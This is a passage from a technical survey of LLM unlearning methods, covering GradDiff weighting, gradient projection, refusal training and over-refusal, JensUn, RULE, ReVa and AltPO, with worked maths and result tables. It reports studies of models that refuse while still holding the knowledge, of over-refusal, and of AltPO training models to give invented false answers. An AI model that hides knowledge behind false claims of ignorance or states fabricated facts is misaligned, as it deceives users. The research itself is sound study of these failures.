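One response is to choose the weight more carefully. In the linear case, GradDiff has a minimum only if ρ/n times the largest eigenvalue of K_ff is below 1. Zhao and colleagues set ρ so that this product was 0.3. ρ then varied about tenfold between random forget sets, but training was stable on all 330 sets they tried, with no separate tuning. Calculating K_ff in full is not feasible for a large language model, so developers usually find a good weight by trial and error.

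Batorski and Swoboda automated the trials and let the form of the loss vary too. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote ten candidate losses as code. A program trained a model with each loss, scored the model with forgetting and utility weighted equally, and returned the results to Qwen, which revised the best candidates. Two rounds of revision brought the total to 65 losses, and the whole search took 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

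The table lists the winners and omits averages over examples. *f* and *r* are the new model's average log-probabilities per token for a forget-set and a retain-set answer, and *f₀* and *r₀* are the same values for the original model.

| Benchmark | Loss found |
|---|---|
| TOFU 5% | 1.2(f − f₀) − (r − r₀) |
| TOFU 10% | exp(f − f₀) − 0.6 · exp(r − r₀) |
| MUSE books | 0.7f − r + 0.3 · max(r₀ − r, 0) |
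| MUSE news | 0.35 · min(f − r, 1) |
| WMDP | 1.5(f − f₀) − (r − r₀) |

Most of these losses are less novel than they look, because they reduce to GradDiff or variants of it. The original model's log-probabilities do not depend on the weights being trained, so they drop out of the gradient wherever they are only added or subtracted. The losses for TOFU 5% and WMDP are therefore GradDiff with forget weights of 1.2 and 1.5. The loss for the MUSE books is GradDiff with a forget weight of 0.7 and an extra gradient that raises the likelihood of retain-set answers that have become less likely than they were. The loss for MUSE news is GradDiff with a cap that removes the gradient when the forget-set text is much more likely than the retain-set text. Only the loss for TOFU 10% has a clearly different form. The gradient of its forget term shrinks in proportion to exp(f − f₀), so it saturates as NPO's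 does.

The results were nevertheless much better than those of the GradDiff baseline:

| | Original | GradDiff | SimNPO | EvoMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, ROUGE on the retain set | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| TOFU 5%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| WMDP, error rate on biology questions | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, accuracy on MMLU | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On TOFU 5%, the winning loss has the same form as the baseline it beat, so the improvement presumably comes from the weight, training length and other settings. Batorski and Swoboda tuned SimNPO extensively on TOFU 10% to show that tuning alone did not explain their results, but that test doesn't cover GradDiff. The search also picked the best of 65 losses using the benchmark's own scores, which makes the winner look better than it would on a new task.

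The selection score is highest for maximum forgetting, not for resemblance to a retrained model. On TOFU 5%, the winning loss therefore removed more than retraining did. The model's answers to forget-set questions had no overlap with the correct ones, while the retrained model's ROUGE was 0.39. The loss for MUSE news removed too little knowledge, leaving forget-set knowledge at 51.2, against 33.3 for the retrained model, although its privacy score of 4.4 was within the target range.

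Batorski and Swoboda argue that each dataset needs its own loss, and a transfer test partly supports this. The loss found for TOFU 5%, used unchanged on TOFU 10%, did as well as the loss found for TOFU 10%, with a utility of 0.58 for both. But on MUSE news, it left forget-set knowledge at 64.2 and the privacy score at −99.8, about the same as in a model without unlearning.

### Projecting out the harmful part of a step

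Changing the weight changes the size of a forgetting step but not its direction. *GRU* (2025) describes unlearning as a problem with two objectives, removal and retention. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) treats retention as the primary task and allows forgetting only where the two do not conflict. It argues against aiming for a balanced compromise between them.

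Gradient projection puts this idea into practice. If *u* is the proposed forgetting step and *g* the gradient of the retain loss, the projected step is

u′ = u − (u · g ÷ ‖g‖²) g

Suppose *g* is (1, 0) and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The original step raises the retain loss by about 0.6. The projected step is (0, 0.8), which leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, that is, for very small steps. Scaled back to length 1, it raises the forget loss 80% as fast as the original step.

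*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the percentage of forgetting speed left after projection is the sine of the angle between the forget and retain gradients. If the cosine of the angle is 0.95, only 31% remains. The paper found that the two gradients pointed partly in the same direction in every setting measured, and strongly so on TOFU. Projection therefore slows forgetting the most where it also prevents the most harm. In the one-weight example, both gradients lie along the same line, so projection removes the forget step completely. Ordinary training on the retain set then takes θ to 1, the retrained value.

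Cai and colleagues use projection in a method called ROSU. It takes a trial step that raises the forget loss without changing the retain loss to first order, then measures the retain gradient at the new point. The final update combines a correction based on that gradient with a projected forgetting step. ROSU came closer to retraining than the other methods on three image datasets, but Cai and colleagues describe it only as competitive on TOFU and WMDP.

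*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects the forget gradient away from several retain-set gradients at once. Its measure of angles accounts for how the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient. The method works with existing losses and adds less than 3% to the running time. The table gives the paper's results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU's 10% set. Extraction strength measures how easily a model can reconstruct an answer from part of it.

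| | Retain-set extraction (higher is better) | Forget-set extraction (lower is better) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GradDiff | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| GradDiff with projection | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| NPO with projection | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| SimNPO with projection | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

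Projection helped all three methods, and SimNPO also forgot more. But GradDiff and NPO still lost most of their ability to reproduce retain-set answers, even though each projected step was supposed to leave the retain loss unchanged. That guarantee holds only to first order and only for the small batch of retain examples used in that step, so small errors can add up over many steps and the loss on other examples can rise. Projection also did not help in every test. On the 5% set, it lowered NPO's utility from 0.48 to 0.43. On the MUSE books, GradDiff scored zero for ROUGE on retained knowledge with or without projection.

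Keeping the retain loss steady also does not bring a model's outputs close to the retrained model's. In Zhao and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the projection method had the largest gap of the four methods, at 0.509. In another of their tests, where training stayed close to the retrained model, projection made the gap 7 to 15 times smaller than the formula predicts without projection. The effect of projection therefore seems to depend on where training starts and how far it goes.

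One of Zhou and colleagues' results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions suggests that projection can weaken forgetting. They argue that it does not, because the projected step still lowers the forget loss unless the forget gradient lies entirely in the span of the retain gradients. Without projection, weighted gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 45% to 25%, about the level of guessing, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58% to 26%. With projection, MMLU accuracy recovered to 55%, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose to 38%, which reversed about two-thirds of the forgetting.

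## Training the model to say it does not know

Targeted unlearning trains the model to give a chosen reply, such as "I don't know", to forget-set questions. The target is fluent text and the loss has a lower bound, so the model is less likely to collapse. The usual failures are that the model also refuses questions it should answer, or that it refuses but the old answer remains almost as likely as before once the reply has begun.

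### The IDK loss and IdkPO

Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of 100 refusals, such as "I do not know the answer", and add ordinary training on the retain set:

L_IDK(θ) = average NLL of retain-set answers + average NLL of refusals to forget-set questions

This loss does not include the old answers. Neither term can fall below zero, and the second cannot reach zero if training uses all 100 refusals equally often. In that case, the lowest loss comes from giving each refusal a probability of 0.01, which is an NLL of 4.6 for the whole refusal.

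Maini and colleagues called the method "preference optimisation", although it uses no preferences. It was inspired by DPO, but they found the original DPO loss unstable and difficult to optimise, so they used ordinary training and kept the name. A "PO" baseline taken from TOFU is therefore the IDK loss, which has no term that lowers the probability of any answer.

Other researchers went back to the DPO version, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the forget-set answer as the rejected one. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this version IdkPO. According to that paper, IdkPO scored well on TOFU, but its replies were often nonsensical or inconsistent.

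### What a refusal does to the old answer

The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one. If the model learns to begin its reply with "I" 99% of the time, the first token of the old answer can have a probability of at most 0.01. The IDK loss can change the probabilities of the old answer's later tokens only indirectly, through the shared weights. Those probabilities depend on a context in which the old answer has already begun, and the training data never contain that context.

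If the original model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.95, the answer's NLL is 1.0. If refusal training lowers the first token's probability to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the NLL rises to 5.6, but the length-normalised probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.76. If a user then supplies the first token, the model completes the answer with a probability of 0.38, the same as before refusal training.

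The first token of a TOFU answer rarely reveals the fact to be forgotten. For example, the answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre begins with the author's name and ends with "Historical Fiction". The false answers that TOFU uses for its truth ratio begin with the same words, so making those words less likely reduces the ratio's numerator and denominator by about the same factor. A model could therefore refuse every forget-set question and still have nearly the same truth ratios and forget quality as before unlearning.

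Yuan and colleagues also found that when they applied the IDK loss to TOFU's 5% set, the model's replies changed to refusals but the probability of the original answers hardly changed. Maini and colleagues had warned of this possibility, which they called an "illusion of forgetting".

IdkPO pushes down the probability of every token in the old answer, but this push can weaken before the probability has fallen much. Suppose training reduces a refusal's NLL from 30 to nearly zero while the old answer's NLL stays the same. With β = 0.1, the weight on both parts of the DPO gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. This may help explain why the DPO version forgot less than the other targeted methods on TOFU's 1% set in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

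### Over-refusal

Suppose a model must forget Carmen Montenegro but remember Yevgeny Grimkov, both invented authors in TOFU. The questions "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" and "What genre does Yevgeny Grimkov write in?" differ only in the name, so training the model to refuse the first will also make it more likely to refuse the second.

As a rough illustration, suppose the logit of "I" starts 10 below that of the answer's first token for both questions. Training raises it by 15 for the question about Montenegro and, because the questions overlap in wording, by 90% as much, or 13.5, for the question about Grimkov. The logit of "I" is then 5 above that of the answer's first token for Montenegro and 3.5 above it for Grimkov, so the model refuses the first question 99% of the time and the second 97% of the time.

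Ordinary training on the retain set should counteract this, but averaging the loss over tokens weakens its effect. The first token contributes a seventh of the loss in a seven-token refusal but a twentieth in a 20-token retained answer, so the push towards "I" can be almost three times as strong as the push away from it. In the example, the 97% refusal rate for Grimkov adds only about 0.18 to the average NLL per token of the retained answer, which is easy to overlook in a training log.

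Yuan and colleagues found that word overlap with the correct answers fell almost as fast on the retain set as on the forget set. They argue that the usual retain terms protect the probability of the correct answer, whereas refusal training mostly raises the probability of a refusal. Their remedy, the answer-preservation (AP) loss, acts on both. If *y* is the correct answer to a retain-set question and *y′* is a refusal, then

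L_AP(θ) = −(1/β) · average of ln σ(−β ln[p(y′ | x) ÷ p(y | x)])

This is similar to DPO with the correct answer as the preferred one and the refusal as the rejected one, but it needs no reference model. Its gradient is

∇L_AP = average of W · (∇ln p(y′ | x) − ∇ln p(y | x)), with W = 1 ÷ (1 + [p(y | x) ÷ p(y′ | x)]^β)

Each training step therefore makes the refusal less likely and the correct answer more likely, and W sets how strongly. The loss has little effect until the model begins to over-refuse, and its effect grows as refusals become more likely. With β = 0.1, a correct answer with an NLL of 2 and a refusal with an NLL of 40 give a weight of 0.02. If the refusal's NLL falls to 5, the weight rises to 0.43. If the refusal becomes the more likely reply, with an NLL of 1 against 6 for the correct answer, the weight is 0.62.

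The table shows the results of refusal training in Yuan and colleagues' test with 20 real people, using the same scoring as the earlier comparison with the entropy loss.

| | Forgetting | Utility on other people | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| IDK loss | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| IdkPO with retain-set training | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
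| IDK with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Each zero is a harmonic mean, so one measurement near zero is enough to produce it. The zeros still reflect a serious problem, because these models responded to questions about other people almost as they did to questions about the 20 they were meant to forget. The models also did worse on TriviaQA, whose short questions resemble those in the forget set, but their scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

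Answer preservation fixed most of the problem on questions about other people without reducing forgetting, but the TriviaQA score still fell by a third. The method also depends on having enough retain data. When Yuan and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU nine times in a row, answers on the shrinking retain set stayed good, but general knowledge deteriorated, and utility was nearly zero by the end. Topping up the retain set to 2,000 examples with data from an unrelated instruction dataset largely prevented this.

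### JensUn

At the start of training, a refusal is very unlikely and the IDK loss pushes towards it at full strength. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, argue that these first large steps do lasting damage. Their method, JensUn, replaces the NLL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions P and Q with the average M = ½(P + Q),

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

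JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence in both terms of its loss. Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The forget term measures how far the model's predictions are from the target "No idea", and the retain term measures how far they are from the original model's predictions.

If *q* is the probability of the next target token, the total size of the gradient on the logits is 2(1 − q) for the NLL and q(1 − q) · ln[(1 + q) ÷ q] for the JSD.

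| Probability of the target token | NLL gradient | JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2.00 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

JensUn's retain term, like the KL retain term, has no gradient at first. If the forget term uses the NLL, it therefore dominates the early steps. With the JSD, both gradients start near zero and grow together, but the model initially learns very slowly from a target to which it assigns almost no probability.

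Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 rewordings of the question, asked both alone and after three other questions with their answers. The win rate compares the unlearned model's replies to general requests with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality. All results are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

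| | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 54.3 | 0.42 |
| KL divergence | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

The KL row is the most informative comparison, because both losses removed practically all the facts but the JSD did less harm. JensUn also seldom made the model refuse related questions. Only 4.2% of 4,000 replies to retain-set questions were refusals or degenerate text. Forgetting was just as complete when "Don't know that" replaced "No idea".

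JensUn did less well when Singh and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of ten famous people from a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, using RWKU. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 6.1% on forget-set questions, but also from 60.8% to 42.4% on related questions. Plain refusal training left accuracy on related questions at 59.2% but lowered forget-set accuracy only to 74.8%, so the model still answered almost as many questions correctly as before when the wording changed. The same kind of training had caused severe over-refusal in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The forget sets may partly explain the difference, because Singh and colleagues used paragraphs of text and Yuan and colleagues used questions.

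### JensUn++

JensUn repeats "No idea" until the target is as long as the old answer. This trains the model to keep generating text after it has refused, and it does so in practice. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, which shares three authors with the JensUn paper, describes a model trained to forget Britney Spears's conservatorship. Its reply started with the "No" of "No idea" but became "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", and then repeated itself.

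The same paper, from July 2026, introduces JensUn++, which keeps the JSD in both terms but changes most other parts of the method. To choose the refusal, the researchers asked each original model about facts that do not exist and used its typical reply, which for Llama was "I am unable to verify this information." The model already tends to give this reply, so learning it should require smaller changes. Adding "Unfortunately," at the start reduced the remaining knowledge further.

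JensUn++ also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to answer, the context that the IDK loss never covers. For each example, it keeps a random number of tokens from the old answer and puts the refusal after them. Suppose the question is how long after lift-off the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and the old answer begins "73 seconds". If training keeps these two words and each is one token, the targets are:

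| Text so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| The question | Unfortunately |
| The question, then "73" | Unfortunately |
| The question, then "73 seconds" | Unfortunately |
| The question, then "73 seconds Unfortunately" | The rest of the refusal |

Two further changes affect the balance between the terms. One gives the first token of each sequence half of the total weight, because a wrong first token makes the rest of the reply go wrong. This also counteracts the dilution that makes over-refusal hard to correct. The other rescales the forget term at each step so that its gradient on the logits is about as large as the retain term's.

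The researchers made the same Llama 3.2 model forget four topics one after another. The first column below counts a fact as known if the model reveals it in response to any version of the question, including indirect versions that don't name the topic. The closest questions are about the same subject but not the forgotten event. One example is a question about the date of Challenger's first flight.

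| | Forget-set facts still known (%) | Gibberish on forget-set questions (%) | Accuracy on closest retained questions (%) | Accuracy on all retained questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.0 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 53.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 43.3 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 77.2 | 25.3 | 50.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 51.6 |

The 3% comes entirely from the last topic, the conservatorship, where the model could still produce 12% of the facts. Questions in French or Spanish, role-play and other attempts to get round the refusal revealed no more facts. JensUn++ again left 3% of the facts in a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model and caused no gibberish, but accuracy on the closest questions fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

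The new loss explains only part of these results, because all methods in the table were trained on the paper's own dataset, with its carefully graded retain questions. When the Llama model had to forget only the Challenger disaster, JensUn++ and the older JensUn both removed every fact using this dataset, and they scored 50.5% and 49.1% on the retain questions. Since accuracy was very similar in that simpler test, the clearest benefit of JensUn++ is that people can read its refusals.

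### Learning the boundary by reinforcement

The losses so far train the model on refusals chosen in advance. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model generate its own replies and rewards the suitable ones. It starts with ordinary refusal training on a small part of the forget set, then uses reinforcement learning. The first stage is needed because reinforcement learning can't reward refusals if the model never produces any.

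The second stage adds boundary questions. GPT-4o-mini takes a forget-set question and swaps the name, for example replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling, so that the wording stays the same but the model should answer. These questions target over-refusal directly. Each reply can earn up to one point:

- **Forget-set questions:** half a point for a recognisable refusal and half for naming the person in question.
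- **Boundary questions:** half a point for not refusing and half for sufficient word overlap with the original model's answer.

In one version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose it writes four replies to a question about King: a refusal that names him (reward 1), a refusal that does not (0.5), a correct answer that names him (0.5) and a correct answer that does not (0). The average is 0.5, so training reinforces the first reply and discourages the last. It has no effect on the leaked answer that names King, which earns the same reward as the refusal that does not name him. That answer falls below average only when more replies earn 1 than earn 0.

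The tests used the RWKU benchmark and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Word-overlap scores measure forgetting and retention, and an automated rating of how readable, helpful and truthful the replies to forget-set questions are measures naturalness.

| | Forget-set overlap (lower is better) | Naturalness | Retain-set overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
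| First stage of RULE only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE without the first stage | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| RULE without name-swapped questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the boundary questions with questions about an unrelated person. The model then refused almost everything, which is strong evidence that similarly worded questions teach it when to stop refusing. RULE used about 12% of the forget data, and its boundary data was 8% the size of the baselines' retain data. It forgot more than any baseline but also had the lowest retain-set score. The paper's title calls this "Pareto optimality", which means only that no competing method is better on both counts.

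A follow-up, *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), tries to reduce wasted effort in the second stage. If all the replies to a question earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them, which soon happens with easy questions. The method therefore stores the groups of replies with low average rewards and trains on them again later, with weights that correct for how much the model has changed since it wrote them. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, this raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2. On RWKU, forget-set overlap improved from 27.7 to 24.2 and the retain score barely changed, but naturalness fell from 89.1 to 82.1. Replay added 5–11% to the training time. Storing groups at random, rather than choosing the difficult ones, removed the benefit.

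### When "I don't know" is untrue

A fluent, well-targeted refusal can still misrepresent what the model knows. *Unlearners Can Lie* proposes a standard of honest unlearning, under which the model should stay useful and honest on the retain set. On the forget set, it should actually lose the knowledge, admit that it does not know, and keep to this when the question is reworded or repeated. Inventing a substitute answer counts as dishonest, and so does abandoning a refusal after a mild follow-up. None of the nine existing methods in the study met the whole standard.

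The study mainly used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the biology questions in WMDP. The IDK loss with answer preservation produced many refusals, but the model could still pick the right answers in a multiple-choice test. On a second model with 8 billion parameters, refusals rose only from 6% to 15%, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 71%. These results are as expected, since the loss trains the opening of a written reply and never acts on the old answer.

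The training data may have made the result worse. The researchers generated questions about biological weapons and paired them with replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." This reply is a refusal to answer rather than a statement that the model does not know. Many WMDP questions are also about technical biology and never mention weapons. The study is therefore better evidence that refusals can hide knowledge than of how often a well-designed IDK loss would hide it.

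Methods based on gradient ascent failed differently. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the second model chose it 71% of the time after NPO. It chose the fifth option just as often when they replaced the text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. In a separate test with shuffled options, Zephyr chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. NPO had taught the models to avoid the usual options, and they appeared to admit ignorance only because of where "I don't know" was placed.

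The study's own method, ReVa, does not train on the text of a refusal. It starts from a model that has already gone through RMU, which disrupts knowledge by pushing the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a random direction. The researchers then ask this model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, and average its activations just before it replies. The result is a refusal direction, *r*. Further training moves the activations *h* on forget-set text towards it:

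L_ReVa(θ) = average of ‖h − c · r‖²

where *c* sets the strength. A second term preserves the activations on ordinary text. The table shows how often Zephyr refused forget-set questions, and how often it still did so when asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. BLUR is a variant of RMU that takes more care to protect retained knowledge.

| | Refused at first (%) | Refused both times (%) |
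|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then IDK training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

ReVa produced about as many refusals as IDK training, and the model stood by them more often when asked a follow-up question. ReVa took six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK training. However, the follow-up was a yes-or-no question, and "yes" counted as standing by the refusal, so a model that tends to agree would score well. The original model stood by 83% of its few refusals, compared with 75% for RMU with ReVa.

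In a harder test with several reworded follow-ups, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 52% in the second and 25% in the fifth. ReVa also depends on RMU disrupting the knowledge first. Without RMU, the model refused only 2.4% of the questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy was still 64.7%, the same as before unlearning.

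## Training the model to give a different plausible answer

A developer who wants fluent replies to forget-set questions can also train the model to answer them with invented facts. If a user asked what a forgotten author's parents did for a living, the model would give plausible but false occupations, much as a retrained model does when it guesses. The main loss of this kind is alternate preference optimisation (AltPO), which Anmol Mekala, Vineeth Dorna and colleagues introduced in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

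AltPO is designed to fix problems with two earlier losses. NPO lowers the probability of the old answer but gives the model no example of what to say instead. IdkPO trains the model to give stock refusals, but these are very unlike its usual answers, so learning them takes larger changes to the weights.

### How AltPO works

In AltPO, the original model writes the replacement answers. Its prompt contains a forget-set question, the old answer and an instruction to write another version with different but plausible facts. Mekala and colleagues left sample answers out of the prompt because these biased the results. They generated five alternatives for each question, sampling each token with the probability the model gave it. For a question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the alternatives described the father as a florist, a dentist, an audiologist and, in two identical answers,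 a renowned chef.

Each alternative then becomes the preferred answer in DPO, and the old answer is the rejected one. If r_a and r_f are the probabilities of the alternative and the old answer under the new model, each divided by its probability under the original model, then

L_AltPO(θ) = −(2/β) · average of ln σ(β ln r_a − β ln r_f) + λ · average NLL of retain-set answers

The first average covers every forget-set question and all its alternatives. Its gradient is

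average of W · (∇ln p(y_f | x) − ∇ln p(y_a | x)), with W = 2σ(β ln r_f − β ln r_a)

where y_f is the old answer and y_a the alternative. As in NPO, the weight W starts at 1 and fades during training.

Suppose the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, and every answer begins "Carmen Montenegro writes". The original model then assigns a probability of 0.90 to "historical fiction" and 0.02 to each of five alternatives, such as "romance". The table shows the forget term for β = 0.1.

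| | Old answer | Each alternative | Forget loss | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.02 | 13.9 | 1 |
| Partway through | 0.05 | 0.19 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| Later | 0.001 | 0.20 | 6.8 | 0.57 |

In the middle row, ln r_f is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.90) = −2.89 and ln r_a is ln(0.19 ÷ 0.02) = 2.25. The difference is 5.14, and multiplying by β gives 0.514, so the loss is 20 · ln(1 + e^−0.514), or 9.4.

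Both answers begin with "Carmen Montenegro writes", and these words do not affect the gradient because the push to make them more likely cancels the push to make them less likely. AltPO therefore acts on the words that differ without anyone having to mark them. The cancellation is exact only until the answers diverge, and three of the five alternatives about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents diverged from the old answer within the first two words.

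W also falls slowly. Five equally likely alternatives can't each have a probability above 0.2, so each can add at most 2.3 to the difference. The rest has to come from the old answer, whose probability would need to drop to about 10⁻¹² before W reached 0.1. With IdkPO, by contrast, W can shrink before the old answer becomes any less likely. AltPO keeps lowering the old answer's probability for longer, but nothing in the loss stops the decline at the retrained model's level.

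### Checking what the model writes

TOFU's two scores don't fall if a model writes nonsense only when asked about a forgotten author, so Mekala and colleagues added two more measures.

Forget utility is the share of replies to forget-set questions that GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, rates as coherent and consistent with the question. The judge does not check whether a reply is true. It accepts refusals and fluent made-up answers, but rejects a reply that changes the person's name. A model that still gives the old answers also scores well, so forget utility is useful only alongside evidence of forgetting.

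Cleanness indistinguishability measures whether the unlearned model produces gibberish as rarely as the retrained model. A small classifier estimates the probability that each reply is not gibberish, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares these probabilities for the two models. The score is the test's p-value, as in forget quality. The researchers also tried scoring replies by the probability another language model assigned to them, but repetitive gibberish scored well.

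The cleanness test can detect differences that a reader would hardly notice, so a low p-value doesn't show that the replies are visibly broken. On TOFU's 10% set, the original model had a p-value of 0.00017, below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though its forget utility was 1.0. The classifier's average was 0.93 for the original model and 0.96 for the retrained one.

### Results on TOFU

In 2024, models trained with AltPO gave much more sensible replies than models trained with older losses, and scored no worse on TOFU's own measures. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 10% set, averaged over three random seeds. Mekala and colleagues tuned the learning rate and loss settings separately for each method.

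| | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility | Cleanness indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.00017 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GradDiff | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | practically 0 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

GradDiff had slightly higher model utility than the original model, but 99% of its replies to forget-set questions failed the judge's test. NPO and AltPO both passed on forget quality, and the difference between their scores (0.68 and 0.74) means little. Their replies differed far more. The NPO model produced a string of word fragments when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. When asked about both parents, the AltPO model gave the invented answer that the father was an actor and the mother a military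 officer. AltPO's forget utility fell short of 1 mainly because the model sometimes changed a name slightly.

The paper gives NPO's forget utility as 0.52 in its ablation table but 0.20 in a more detailed table. The figure of 0.20 has better support, because it was already in the paper's first version and varies by only about 0.007 between seeds. AltPO's advantage is large with either figure.

AltPO led less consistently on the smaller forget sets. On the 5% set, its forget quality was almost the same as NPO's (0.26 and 0.24), but its forget utility was 0.83, compared with 0.35 for NPO. On the 1% set, the judge accepted every reply from IdkPO and 83% of those from AltPO, although IdkPO reduced model utility to 0.52. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the 10% set, AltPO's forget quality was 0.51 and its forget utility 0.86, but its cleanness indistinguishability was 0.00003. Its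 replies usually made sense but were still distinguishable from the retrained model's on this last test.

AltPO trains the model to prefer answers like the false ones in TOFU's truth ratio, which are correct answers with some facts changed. This probably helps AltPO's forget quality. The tuning also used forget quality to choose the settings, and computing forget quality requires a retrained model.

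### Which parts of AltPO matter

Mekala and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the loss, again with Llama 2 on the 10% set.

| Forget term | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the alternatives | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 |
| DPO-style loss on the alternatives only | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 |
| Ordinary training on the alternatives, with GA on the old answer | 0.14 | 0.61 |
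| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| AltPO with alternatives from a model never trained on TOFU | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Training on the alternatives alone did not produce enough forgetting. Forget quality was 2.5 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a gap of about 0.26 between the truth-ratio curves, compared with 0.34 before unlearning. Learning new facts evidently leaves much of the old knowledge in place, so the loss needs to lower the old answer's probability directly.

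How the loss penalises the old answer also matters. Adding gradient ascent (GA) on the old answer raised forget quality above the threshold, but only about half the replies were sensible. Unlike the DPO loss, GA has no weight that shrinks as the model comes to prefer the new answer.

The original model can produce the correct answer, so if it follows instructions poorly, it might include some of the correct facts in its alternatives. The last row shows the results of using a Llama 2 model not trained on TOFU, which avoided this problem and did about as well.

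The researchers also varied the number of alternative answers. They measured self-confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its own replies to forget-set questions. The third column shows forget quality converted into the size of the gap between the two truth-ratio curves.

| Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Approximate gap | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
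| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0 | 0.89 |

A model trained on one alternative can become certain of a single false answer, whereas training on several makes it divide its probability among them. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a developer could then filter out uncertain replies to limit misinformation. But the benefit of using five alternatives is smaller than the p-values imply, because one already barely passes the threshold and moving to five closes the gap by only about 0.04. Training on a single alternative from the model that had never seen TOFU reached a forget quality of 0.44, so the source of the alternatives may matter as much as their number. Using more alternatives also made the model less confident than the retrained model, whose confidence was closest to that of the model trained on one.

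### The cost of training on false facts

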